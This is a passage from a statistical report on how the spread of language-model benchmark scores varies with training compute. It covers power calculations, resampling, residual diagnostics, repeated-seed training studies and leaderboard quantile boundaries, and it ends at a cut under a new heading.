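The push that each model gives to log σ, rᵢ² − 1, has a variance of 2, which is the amount of information that one model provides about log σ. Multiplying the push by the model's distance from the average z gives its effect on γ, so the total information about γ is

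2 · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² = 2n · SD(z)².

The standard error is one over the square root of the information:

SE(γ) ≈ 1 / (SD(z) · √(2n)).

Having to estimate the centre makes little difference in large samples, because the errors in the estimates of μ and log σ are uncorrelated. The code for the normal distribution in the gamlss-dev manual includes both the 2 for log σ and the 0 for the cross-term with μ. The formula also assumes that γ is small enough for all models to provide about the same information on the spread.

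A test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true γ is 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies this threshold to the MIT data, where SD(z) is about 0.95, and to a hypothetical set of 60 frontier models.

| Data | Models | SD(z) | SE of γ | γ found 80% of the time | Rise in spread per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries, if independent | 809 | 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.07 | 8% |
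| One entry per base model | 211 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Frontier models, full range | 60 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.27 | 31% |
| Frontier models, upper half of range | 60 | 0.57 | 0.160 | 0.45 | 57% |

The last row is the realistic one for the frontier, since frontier models cover a narrower range of compute. (The upper half of a normal distribution has about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the whole.) If γ were 0.2, as in one version of the running example, the test would detect it 97% of the time with 211 base models but only 24% of the time with 60 frontier models. Leaderboard data can therefore show whether the spread changes substantially across ordinary open models, but 60 models and one benchmark are not enough to show this for the frontier unless the change is very large.

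These figures are optimistic. With the heavy-tailed t distribution introduced earlier, the standard error is 1.6 times as large, or about 0.08 for the 211 base models. Noise in compute estimates also makes the change harder to detect, even if we know the size of the noise and include it in the likelihood. In the running example, an error of the size Epoch AI labels "Likely" nearly doubles the standard error of γ.

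### Resampling whole families

The first row of the table is for 809 independent models, but most of the entries are versions of 211 base models. The earlier standard deviations were 0.4 between base models and 0.3 between versions of the same base model. With these values, the logits of two versions of the same base model have a correlation of 0.64, and their squared residuals have a correlation of 0.64², or 0.41. If each base model had the average of 3.6 entries, the true standard error would be about 0.04 instead of 0.026. It would be even larger if a few very large families were at one end of the compute range.

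A bootstrap deals with this without a formula. It draws 211 base models at random with replacement, includes all of a model's entries each time that model is drawn, refits both equations and records γ. After about two thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Resampling individual entries instead would treat each version of a base model as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow.

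Base models from the same developer may also resemble each other. Mertens and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated the slope of the centre, and got a standard error of 0.192. If the entries had been independent, it would have been about 0.04, even with a residual standard deviation of one logit. Assuming independence could also understate the standard error of γ, so the analyst should resample whole developers as well. But only a handful of companies train the largest models, so some resamples will contain almost none of them and the interval will be unreliable.

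### Quantile residuals and worm plots

Every test so far, except Koenker's version of Breusch–Pagan, depends on the assumed distribution. *Randomized Quantile Residuals* (Dunn and Smyth, 1996) defined quantile residuals in a general form that allows the same check for any distribution. To get the residual for a score, we calculate the probability that the fitted model gives to that score or a lower one, then find the point on a standard normal distribution with the same probability below it.

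For example, a beta regression might predict a mean of 0.75 with a precision φ of 16 for an AI model that actually scores 0.90. The fitted distribution puts 94.4% of its probability below 0.90, so the quantile residual is 1.59. Dividing the distance from the mean by the standard deviation would give only 1.43, because this beta distribution is skewed. For counts of right answers, the method picks a random point within the range of cumulative probability that the observed count covers. Repeating this a few times helps check that the random choice doesn't affect the conclusion.

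If the fitted distribution is right, the residuals follow a standard normal distribution at every level of compute, apart from errors in the estimated coefficients. A worm plot shows where they don't. *Worm plot to diagnose fit in quantile regression* (van Buuren, 2007) describes it as a series of detrended quantile plots, one for each range of the predictor. The plot for each compute group shows each residual minus the value expected at its rank in a normal sample, plotted against that expected value. The points form a string, the "worm", which is roughly flat and near zero when the fit is good.

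A worm that lies entirely above zero means that the fitted centre is too low for that group, and one that slopes upward means that the fitted spread is too small. Skewness bends the worm into a U or an arch, and tails heavier or lighter than the model assumes bend it into an S. If we fit a constant σ of 0.5 to data with γ = 0.2, the worm has a slope of about −0.33 at z = 22 and +0.49 at z = 26. A steady change in slope across groups is good evidence that the spread changes with compute, while vertical shifts between groups suggest a problem with the fitted centre.

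### A straight line through a bend

If the fitted centre is off by m, the apparent variance rises by m², and the centre may well follow a curve in real data. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from the main developers at the median training compute and estimated a slope of 1.10 for the lower half and 0.47 for the upper half. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors if the errors in the two estimates are independent.

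The next table applies those slopes to 320 invented models, most of them small. The true standard deviation is 0.5 at every level of compute, and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares.

| z | Models | True centre (logit) | Fitted line | Apparent SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100 | −2.00 | −1.89 | 0.51 |
| 23 | 100 | −0.90 | −0.94 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
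| 26 | 10 | 1.14 | 1.92 | 0.93 |

The small models mostly determine the line, which overshoots the large ones. The apparent spread almost doubles at 10²⁶ FLOP, the Breusch–Pagan statistic is near 8, and the regression in step 3 implies a γ of about 0.11. All of this comes from the bend, since the standard deviation around each group's own mean is still 0.5.

The bend's effect on the apparent spread depends on where it lies relative to the models. With equal numbers of models on either side, the same bend would produce a hump in the middle and no overall trend. If weak models all score near chance and the curve rises only at high compute, a straight line can fit the small models poorly instead, and the spread may seem to fall as compute increases. A more flexible curve for the centre is again the remedy, but a very flexible one can follow the ten largest models too closely and make their spread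 look slightly too small. The result should therefore hold for more than one reasonable curve.

### Leaving out the release date

Mixing old and new models also adds spread. If new models score d logits higher than old ones and make up a share q of the models at some level of compute, the extra variance is d²q(1−q). This is largest when half the models are new and zero when all of them are.

Suppose d is 0.7, about the size of the effect Mertens and colleagues found, and the share of newer models is 50% at z = 23, 70% at z = 24, 90% at z = 25 and 100% at z = 26. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 at every z, the apparent standard deviations are 0.61, 0.59, 0.54 and 0.50. These give a γ of about −0.07, which is 1.3 standard errors from zero with 211 base models but would look significant to an analyst who treated 809 entries as independent.

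Adding the date to the equation for the centre removes this false fall only if the date has the same effect at every level of compute, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. In the split sample, the main developers' larger models scored 0.80 higher in the last period than in the first, but their smaller models scored only 0.26 higher, with a standard error of 0.47. If the effect does differ in this way, a single date effect would be too small for large models and too big for small ones, and would leave false spread at both ends. An interaction between date and compute fixes this, though it needs data from several periods at each level of compute.

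### Developers with different slopes

Some developers may gain more from extra compute than others. Let developer j's typical logit be aⱼ + bⱼz, where z now stands for the distance from a central value such as 24. If the spread within each developer is σ, the variance among all models at z is

Var(a) + 2z·Cov(a,b) + Var(b)·z² + σ².

The total spread can change with compute even if the last two coefficients don't. If a and b are uncorrelated, the spread is smallest at the central compute value and grows in both directions. For example, if SD(b) = 0.3 and the total standard deviation is 0.5 at the centre, it is 0.58 at one power of ten from the centre and 0.78 at two. The spread would therefore rise with compute in a dataset that lies mainly above the central value and fall in one that lies mainly below it.

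An SD(b) of 0.3 is plausible. In *AI Cartography*, differences between contributors account for 17% of the variance in slopes, which gives those differences a standard deviation of about 39% of the average slope. For an average slope of 0.8, that would be 0.31. The comparison is rough because the paper's slopes relate raw scores to the number of parameters, and its contributors differ in documentation and availability as well as in training.

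The title of Breusch and Pagan's paper mentions random coefficient variation because their test also responds to differences in slope, such as those between developers. Whether this counts as a false signal depends on whether the forecaster knows who will train the next model, because the spread among all developers has widened but the spread around one developer's own line may not have changed. Fitting a separate slope for each developer, as random effects in the equation for the centre, distinguishes the two cases. This requires several models per developer over a wide range of compute, which few developers have released.

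### What would justify a conclusion

No single p-value is enough, given how many things can imitate a changing spread. For one benchmark and one choice of units, these results would justify a conclusion:

- The spread rises if the interval for γ from resampling base models lies entirely above zero. It should stay there when the centre can bend, when the effect of the release date can vary with compute, and when the data include only Confident compute estimates. The worm plots should show no large errors in the centre.
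- The spread falls if the interval lies entirely below zero under the same checks, and the fall also appears among models of similar age.
- The direction cannot be determined if the interval includes zero, or if the sign depends on one developer or on the shape of the curve for the centre. A narrow interval is still useful. One from −0.08 to 0.10, for instance, would rule out a rise of more than about 11% per tenfold increase in compute.

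## What repeated training runs show

Training one recipe several times with different random seeds is the most direct way to find out whether scale itself makes scores more or less variable. The runs share their data, architecture and developer, so differences between companies can't affect the spread. On most benchmarks the spread between seeds is small, and the experiments so far show no clear trend with training compute. The main exception is when a benchmark tests a skill that some runs learn and others don't. Near the scale where runs begin to learn the skill, scores split into two groups, and the spread rises and then falls as compute increases.

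### How much identical recipes differ

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, using about 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per model. The models shared the Llama 2 architecture and differed only in the seed for their initial weights. The table compares the standard deviation across the ten finished models with the noise from the choice of questions, √(p(1−p)/n), and also gives the standard deviation across models in approximate logits.

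| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | SD between seeds | SD from choice of questions | SD between seeds in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.04 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 0.79 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.13 |
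| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 0.12 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.17 |

The running example used a standard deviation of 0.5 logits between released models. Random seeds would account for about 11% of the corresponding variance on HumanEval and less than 1% on ARC Challenge.

Madaan and colleagues also tested each model at 21 points during training, from 10 billion to 210 billion tokens, a 21-fold range of compute. On the three benchmarks they plotted (ARC Challenge, GSM8K and HumanEval), the spread between seeds stayed roughly constant while scores rose. However, a half-trained model is not equivalent to a smaller, fully trained one. On GSM8K and HumanEval, where scores start near zero, a constant spread in scores would also mean a shrinking spread in logits.

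To see whether the spread changes with model size, we need repeated runs at several sizes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Forty-five of the fifty runs were new. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens of mostly English text, so training compute ranged from 2.5 × 10¹⁹ to 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The seed determined both the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches.

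Accuracy was similar across seeds at every size, except for two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the largest size. Those two had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with much lower accuracy than the others. This is weak evidence that training becomes less reliable with scale, because two failures placed at random among the fifty runs would land at the same size 18% of the time.

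The paper lists a variance in average performance of 0.98 for the largest models and 0.58 to 0.84 for the others, but these figures are not evidence that raw spread changes with model size. Van der Wal and colleagues had first rescaled the scores on each of four tasks to a standard deviation of 1 within each size, which removes any difference in raw spread. The average of four such scores has a variance of (1 + 3ρ)/4, where ρ is the average correlation between tasks. A variance of 0.98 therefore means that ρ is about 0.97, so the runs that did badly on one task did badly on all of them. At 160 million parameters, the variance of 0.58 corresponds to a ρ of only 0.44.

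Fifty runs over this range of compute are also too few to detect a moderate trend. The formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about 0.19 for γ, so a test would reliably detect a rise in spread only if it were about 70% or more per tenfold increase in compute.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute for repeated runs that takes less compute. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks on which these models' scores varied more also tended to vary more between checkpoints near the end of a single run. Across benchmarks, the R² between the variation across checkpoints and the variation across models was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order.

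Heineman and colleagues measured checkpoint noise in much larger models, using the last 30 checkpoints of four OLMo 2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI trained with between 2 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The standard deviation as a share of the mean score fell from 0.153 to 0.024 on GSM8K, from 0.124 to 0.037 on HumanEval and from 0.021 to 0.014 on ARC Challenge.

I don't read this as proof that larger models vary less between seeds. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives a smaller number when scores improve, even if the standard deviation stays the same. A standard deviation of one percentage point is 0.20 of a mean score of 5% but only 0.025 of a mean of 40%. The correlation between checkpoint noise and seed noise comes from comparing benchmarks at one model size, so checkpoint noise may not track seed noise as models grow.

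Some estimates of seed noise are larger. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random initialisation or data order can swing accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. A swing is presumably the gap between the highest and lowest runs, which averages about two standard deviations for four runs. The standard deviation would then be one or two points, close to the figures for COPA and HumanEval in the table.

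Fine-tuning also adds randomness. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, was repeated, variation between seeds was roughly twice the usual error bar for the choice of questions. In the table above, variation between seeds never exceeds the noise from the choice of questions.

### Overall scores and individual answers

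Models from two training runs can get almost the same score while giving different answers to many questions. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues showed this in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021), using five sizes of BERT, an early language model, with 4 to 24 layers. They pretrained ten models of each size and fine-tuned each one five times, for 50 fine-tuned models per size. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points at every size. Yet two models of the same size with different pretraining seeds gave different answers to 10–11% of the questions.

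A short calculation explains how both can be true. Count each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let v be the average variance of one answer across seeds, and c the average covariance between the answers to two different questions. The score is the mean of n answers, so

variance of score = v/n + (1 − 1/n)·c.

For the largest BERT, v was 0.050. The MNLI development set has about 9,800 questions, so if c were zero, the standard deviation of the score would be √(0.050/9,800), or 0.23 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues observed about the same value. Changing the seed changed many answers, but the changes were nearly independent from question to question and mostly cancelled out in the score.

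Model size did affect the individual answers, though it hardly changed the spread in overall scores. Between the smallest and largest BERT, the part of v that came from pretraining seeds fell from 0.017 to 0.007, and the part from fine-tuning seeds rose from 0.036 to 0.043. Varying only the pretraining seed would therefore make larger models look more consistent, while varying only the fine-tuning seed would make them look less consistent.

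The *PolyPythias* models also disagreed a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked below the level of answers, at the probabilities that these models give to each possible next token. They compared five of the ten seeds at each size, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

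Σ p(s) · ln[p(s)/q(s)],

where p and q are two models' probabilities for token s. It is zero when the models make identical predictions. The runs became more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use context. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest finished training about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, even the larger models ended up further apart than at the start.

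Predictions seem to depend less on the seed as models grow from 14 to 410 million parameters. But we can't assume the same of benchmark scores, because the v/n term is tiny on a long test. The spread in scores depends mainly on c, which is large when many answers are right or wrong together. This can happen when a whole test depends on one skill.

### Scores that split into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiments on this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for every model size and varied width and depth separately.

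The smallest models all failed. Once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split abruptly into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring high. As size increased further, more runs fell into the high-scoring group, and scores within that group rose. The most common score stayed low at first, then jumped at a larger size, while the mean rose fairly gradually.

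A counting task, with 250 seeds per size, gave a similar split. The models learned to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used sequences of 60. Single-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but all of them failed the longer test at every width. At the greatest widths and depths, the failing group disappeared. At intermediate sizes, making the models wider first lowered the mean score and then raised it. The mean fell at first because fewer runs succeeded, even though the scores of successful runs kept improving with width.

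Zhao and colleagues tested whether the split came from the strict scoring, which marks an answer wrong if a single digit is wrong. They replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the token it predicted worst in each problem, averaged over problems. The runs still formed two clusters, which suggests that the strict scoring was not the only cause.

Repeating the full training of a larger language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Instead, the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per mixture for the version with 0.5 billion parameters. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached 0.25 or more. With more than 20%, every run scored around 0.25 or better.

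Scores near zero, far below chance, came from models that didn't answer in the required form. The split between runs therefore mainly reflected whether the model had learned the multiple-choice format. Even the successful runs recovered only some of the original model's knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test to check whether there were two groups. The test measures the largest gap between the cumulative curve of the data and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. They applied it to the loss on MMLU answers, which is continuous, and it rejected a single peak for the 10% mixture (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth peak, so a forecaster who watched only that loss would have had no warning of the split.

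With the same 10% mixture, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better in every run. The spread therefore seems to narrow with scale, though training length may explain part of the difference, since the larger model trained for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two. The number of runs is also uncertain, because the main text gives 80 per mixture and an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. If each run had a 5% chance of failing, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs. All the runs also started from the same pretrained lower layers, so the experiment leaves out most of the randomness in pretraining.

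A grammar task showed the opposite pattern. Models with 3 to 6 layers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test used sentences on which the rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and zero if it follows the other. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models per setting, each from a different seed. When 90% of the sentences meant to teach structure favoured the correct rule, the 3-layer models formed one group around 70%. Most of the 6-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. Each larger model tended to apply one rule more consistently, but scores varied much more across seeds. Here too, the dip test and the continuous loss confirmed the split.

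### Why the spread peaks midway

The Qwen and grammar results are consistent with each other if the spread depends on π, the share of runs that succeed. Successful runs have mean score μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and failed runs have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The mean over all runs is πμ₁ + (1−π)μ₀.

The total variance is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance of the group means. A run's group mean is μ₀ + (μ₁−μ₀)S, where S is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. S has a variance of π(1−π), so

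variance = πσ₁² + (1−π)σ₀² + π(1−π)(μ₁−μ₀)².

The last term has the same form as the extra variance from mixing old and new models, and it also peaks at an even split. (The p(1−p) bound on the variance of any score is the extreme case in which failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 1.)

As an invented example, suppose failed runs average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and successful runs average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.08.

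| π | Mean score | Variance within groups | Variance from the gap | Total SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.058 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.160 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.25 |

The standard deviation is 0.03 before any run succeeds and 0.08 once all of them do. In the middle of the transition, it is several times larger than either value.

A straight line for log σ can't fit this rise and fall in spread. If the three rows represent equal numbers of models at z = 22, 24 and 26, the location-scale model estimates γ at about 0.01 and the standard deviation at about 0.31 everywhere, even with the correct means. That standard deviation is a quarter too low in the middle and about a quarter too high at the ends. The estimate of γ would be 0.25 using only data up to z = 24, and −0.24 using only data from z = 24 onward. The equation for log σ needs a z² term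 or a smooth curve to capture the hump.

This hump in the spread remains on the logit scale, unlike the one earlier in the report, which came purely from the choice of units. Scores of 0.05 and 0.85 are 4.7 logits apart, and that gap alone gives standard deviations of 1.4, 2.3 and 1.4 in the three rows.

A normal distribution also has the wrong shape. At π = 0.5, one with the correct mean and standard deviation puts 38% of its probability on scores between 0.2 and 0.6, where fewer than one run in a thousand would land. A better model would estimate π as an S-shaped function of compute and give each group its own centre and spread. Fitting it requires enough runs to see both groups, but forecasters rarely have more than one run of each recipe.

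### Sudden jumps in capability

Training only one model per size can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose that π rises through 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five model sizes. With the scores above, the mean rises by 0.16 per step, but the researcher sees only one success or failure at each size. In 57% of such experiments, the results switch from failure to success and stay there, which looks like a capability appearing at a particular scale. In another 41%, at least one model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

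Zhao and colleagues followed individual seed numbers across model sizes in their counting data and found both smooth and abrupt curves. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights in models of different sizes, so each curve is effectively a series of separate draws.

The sudden jump in a single run here is real, unlike those that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to strict scoring, because the model either has the skill or lacks it. But the model size at which the jump happens depends partly on luck. No run seems to succeed below some minimum size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which a typical run succeeds, so a single failed model is poor evidence that its scale is too small.

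Madaan and colleagues saw a jump of this kind in a 13-billion-parameter model, which improved abruptly on the standard version of MMLU at around 800 billion tokens. Their ten 7-billion-parameter models were all still near chance after 210 billion tokens. They trained only one 13-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell whether other seeds would have jumped at the same point.

### Applying this to frontier models

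On a broad benchmark, many such transitions could happen at different scales and partly cancel out. If a score is the average of K equally important skills, and each run learns each skill independently with probability π, the gap between success and failure contributes a standard deviation of

(μ₁−μ₀) · √(π(1−π)/K).

With a gap of 0.8 and π = 0.5, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.40 for one skill, 0.08 for 25 and 0.04 for 100. This may be why ordinary benchmarks show so little spread between seeds. The formula fails when the skills share a requirement, such as the answer format in the Qwen experiment. A narrow test of one dangerous capability could also behave more like a test of a single skill.

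It is unknown whether any of this happens at the frontier. The largest models in these repeated runs have 7 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about 7,500 times as much training compute. Even with ten runs at each of two model sizes, researchers could reliably detect a difference in standard deviation only if it were at least 2.5-fold. If each run had a 10% chance of failing, a set of ten would contain no failures 35% of the time.

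Random seeds may also affect scores a good deal during development but add little to the spread among released models, because developers can fix problems before release. They can return to an earlier checkpoint after a loss spike, or train a model further if it lacks an expected skill.

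## What comparisons across released models show

Comparisons of released models show roughly how large the spread in benchmark scores is, but not whether it changes with training compute. On MMLU-Pro, scores for the main developers' models have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 logits around the score expected for their compute, developer and release period. The evidence on whether the spread grows or shrinks is weak and conflicting. Raw scores seem to spread out as models get larger, but a constant spread in logits could produce the same pattern.

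### How much models with equal compute differ

The regression that Mertens and colleagues ran on 809 models has the form

logit(score) = constant + 0.79z + period effect + developer effect + ε,

where they first correct the MMLU-Pro score for guessing, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The equation accounts for 53% of the variance in logits. To divide this among the predictors, they used a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each predictor adds to the R² over every order in which the predictors could enter the regression. Compute gets 32% of the variance across all models and 45% among the ten main developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects get 14–34% and shared progress over time gets 3–10%.

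The remaining 47% of the variance is the spread of interest here, but that percentage doesn't give its width in logits. We can estimate the width from the 41-fold efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the main developers' models, which is about 1.27 logits. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation is about 0.50 logits, the value used in the running example. Near a score of 50%, one standard deviation is about 12 percentage points.

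Some of this is error in the compute estimates. If every estimate were as accurate as those Epoch AI labels "Confident", the true figure would be about 0.44. Heavy tails would raise the figure, since the percentile gap excludes the most extreme fifth of models.

A forecaster who doesn't know which company will train the next model needs a wider distribution. The estimated effects of the ten main developers range from 0.28 for DeepSeek to 1.41 for Nvidia and Microsoft, and their standard deviation is 0.36. Adding that variance to the residual variance gives a total standard deviation of about 0.62. (The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have standard errors near 0.7, so the 0.36 is itself rough.)

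The spread is wider still across all 809 models, most of which come from smaller developers. Multiplying the slope of 0.79 by a standard deviation of 0.95 in z gives 0.75, which is a variance of 0.56. If that variance is the 32% credited to compute, the total is 1.75, and the unexplained 47% has a standard deviation of about 0.9 logits. This calculation treats compute as unrelated to the other predictors, which isn't quite true. Some of the extra width comes from weak models near the floor, where a corrected score of 0.01 is 1.7 logits below one of 0.05. Still, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9 is large enough for the changing mix of developers to make the spread appear to fall with compute when it doesn't.

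The efficiency gap is 186-fold (2.3 powers of ten in compute) on MATH Level 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 41-fold (1.6 powers of ten) on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. A flatter slope on MATH would also widen the gap, even with no extra spread in logits.

The paper's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure comes from breaking down the scores of the top models, and the top model's compute grew about 5,000-fold between the first period (Llama 2-70B) and the last (GPT-4.5). Over such a range, compute would outweigh almost any spread among models trained with the same compute, so the figure doesn't show that this spread is small at the frontier. In fact, GPT-4.5's residual is 1.3 logits lower than Llama 2-70B's, or about two and a half standard deviations.

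### Smaller and larger models compared

The main developers' models have a flatter slope in the upper half of the compute range (0.47, compared with 1.10 in the lower half), so a single straight line makes the poor result of GPT-4.5, the largest model, look more unusual than it is. If the upper-half regression applied to both GPT-4.5 and Llama 2-70B, the difference between their residuals would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.7.

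The R² values of the two halves are similar, at 0.68 for smaller models and 0.61 for larger ones. It's tempting to conclude that the spread is about the same, or slightly greater for large models, since the regression leaves 39% of their variance unexplained compared with 32% for small ones. But these are shares of different totals. The residual standard deviation is

√((1 − R²) · V),

where V is the variance of all the logits in that half. If V is the same in both halves, the residual standard deviation is 10% higher among large models. If the total standard deviation is 20% lower among large models, the residual one is 12% lower. With the two halves about 1.5 apart in average z, the first case gives a spread coefficient γ of about 0.06 and the second gives −0.08.

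The published regression tables omit V, but anyone with the data could calculate it quickly. Even then, with 61 models in each half, γ would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the comparison could detect only a large change.

Another clue is that the developer effects for DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Microsoft and 01.AI, which all have models in both halves, differ much less from one another in the upper half. Qwen also has models in both, but its printed coefficient for small models seems to have lost a minus sign. But including Nvidia changes the result completely. Its effect is zero by definition because it is the baseline for both regressions.

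| Developers included | SD of effects, smaller models | SD of effects, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| The same five and Nvidia | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The spread between developers falls by three quarters as compute increases if Nvidia is excluded, but hardly changes if it is included, because Nvidia's larger models score two logits or more below everyone else's at the same compute. Errors in the estimated effects also inflate all four numbers. Large companies might well converge on similar methods for their most expensive models, which could explain the fall, but a result that depends on one developer can't establish whether the spread rises or falls with compute.

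Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models are another problem at the top of the range. Mertens and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches the standard formula applied to all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. But the model uses only 37 billion parameters per token, and counting only those gives 10²⁴·⁵ FLOP. The higher figure raises the expected score by one logit, so DeepSeek-V3 looks two standard deviations less efficient than it should. If other mixture-of-experts models have the same error, the spread among large models will look too wide.

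A gap of 1.27 logits is equivalent to a difference in compute of about 14 times at the lower-half slope and about 530 times at the upper-half slope, so efficiency factors are a poor way to compare the spread of small and large models.

### The upper edge of the scores

Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.98 conditional quantile on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate is 0.83 on IFEval (following precise instructions), 0.70 on BBH, 0.56 on MMLU-Pro, 0.54 on MATH Level 5, 0.54 on MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and 0.42 on GPQA.

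To test whether the boundaries last, they divided the leaderboard into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to one period and measured the share of new models in the next period that scored at or below it. This share, called coverage, should be 98% if nothing has changed. The S-shaped boundary missed 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, while a flat boundary that ignored compute missed it by 3.6.

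On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, overall coverage stayed within two percentage points of the target. Two points is a large gap at the 0.98 quantile, because coverage of 96% means that twice as many models as expected beat the boundary. For a normal distribution with an unchanged mean, the standard deviation would have to grow by 17% to produce that. Coverage also can't exceed 100%, so it stays within two points of the target even when the boundary is far too high. The result therefore rules out a large rise in the boundary from one period to the next, but not a moderate rise in spread or a fall of any size.

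MATH Level 5 was the main exception. More models than expected scored above the earliest boundary, and later releases in Proteus-2k, the researchers' own set of additional models, raised it further. The boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute, so it climbs more steeply with compute in the later data.

Lower quantiles would show whether this reflects a growing spread or a steeper curve for the typical model. The next table gives invented scores on one test at 10²⁵ FLOP, where the boundary rises from 0.62 to 0.82.

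| | 0.10 quantile | Median | 0.98 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| After, if all models improve equally in logits | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| After, if the whole distribution widens | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| After, if only the best models improve | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

In the first case after the change, only the centre has moved, and the spread in logits is unchanged. In the second, the standard deviation has doubled, so the weak models must have become weaker. In the last, the distribution has changed shape, with a longer upper tail and no change below the median. This would matter just as much to a forecaster interested in exceptional models, but a normal distribution with a larger σ would describe it badly. For any of this to count as a spread that rises with compute, the gaps between quantiles would also have to grow less, or not at all, at low compute.

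Differences in post-training give some reason to expect real widening on MATH. Zhang and colleagues compared official pretrained models with the boundary for models that had further training, such as instruction tuning. The pretrained models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Two models with the same pretraining compute can therefore score very differently on MATH if only one has had good post-training. When a better method appears, the spread should grow while only a few developers use it, then shrink once most have copied it. The moving boundary may reflect the first stage of that process, but checking this would require a median.

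Another difficulty is that there are few models at high compute. The researchers list every base model with at least ten entries in a period. In the first quarter of 2025, Llama 3-8B had 197 entries, but no base model above 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP had ten. At high compute, the boundary therefore depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve and a handful of scores.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary to parameter count, instead of compute, and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the 0.98 quantile rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro between the start and end of the data. These gains can be consistent with the finding that MATH improved mainly at high compute, because models of that size now train on far more text and so use more compute. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, used about ten times as much compute as Llama 2-13B, which is nearly the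 same size.

### Differences in how much models gain from size

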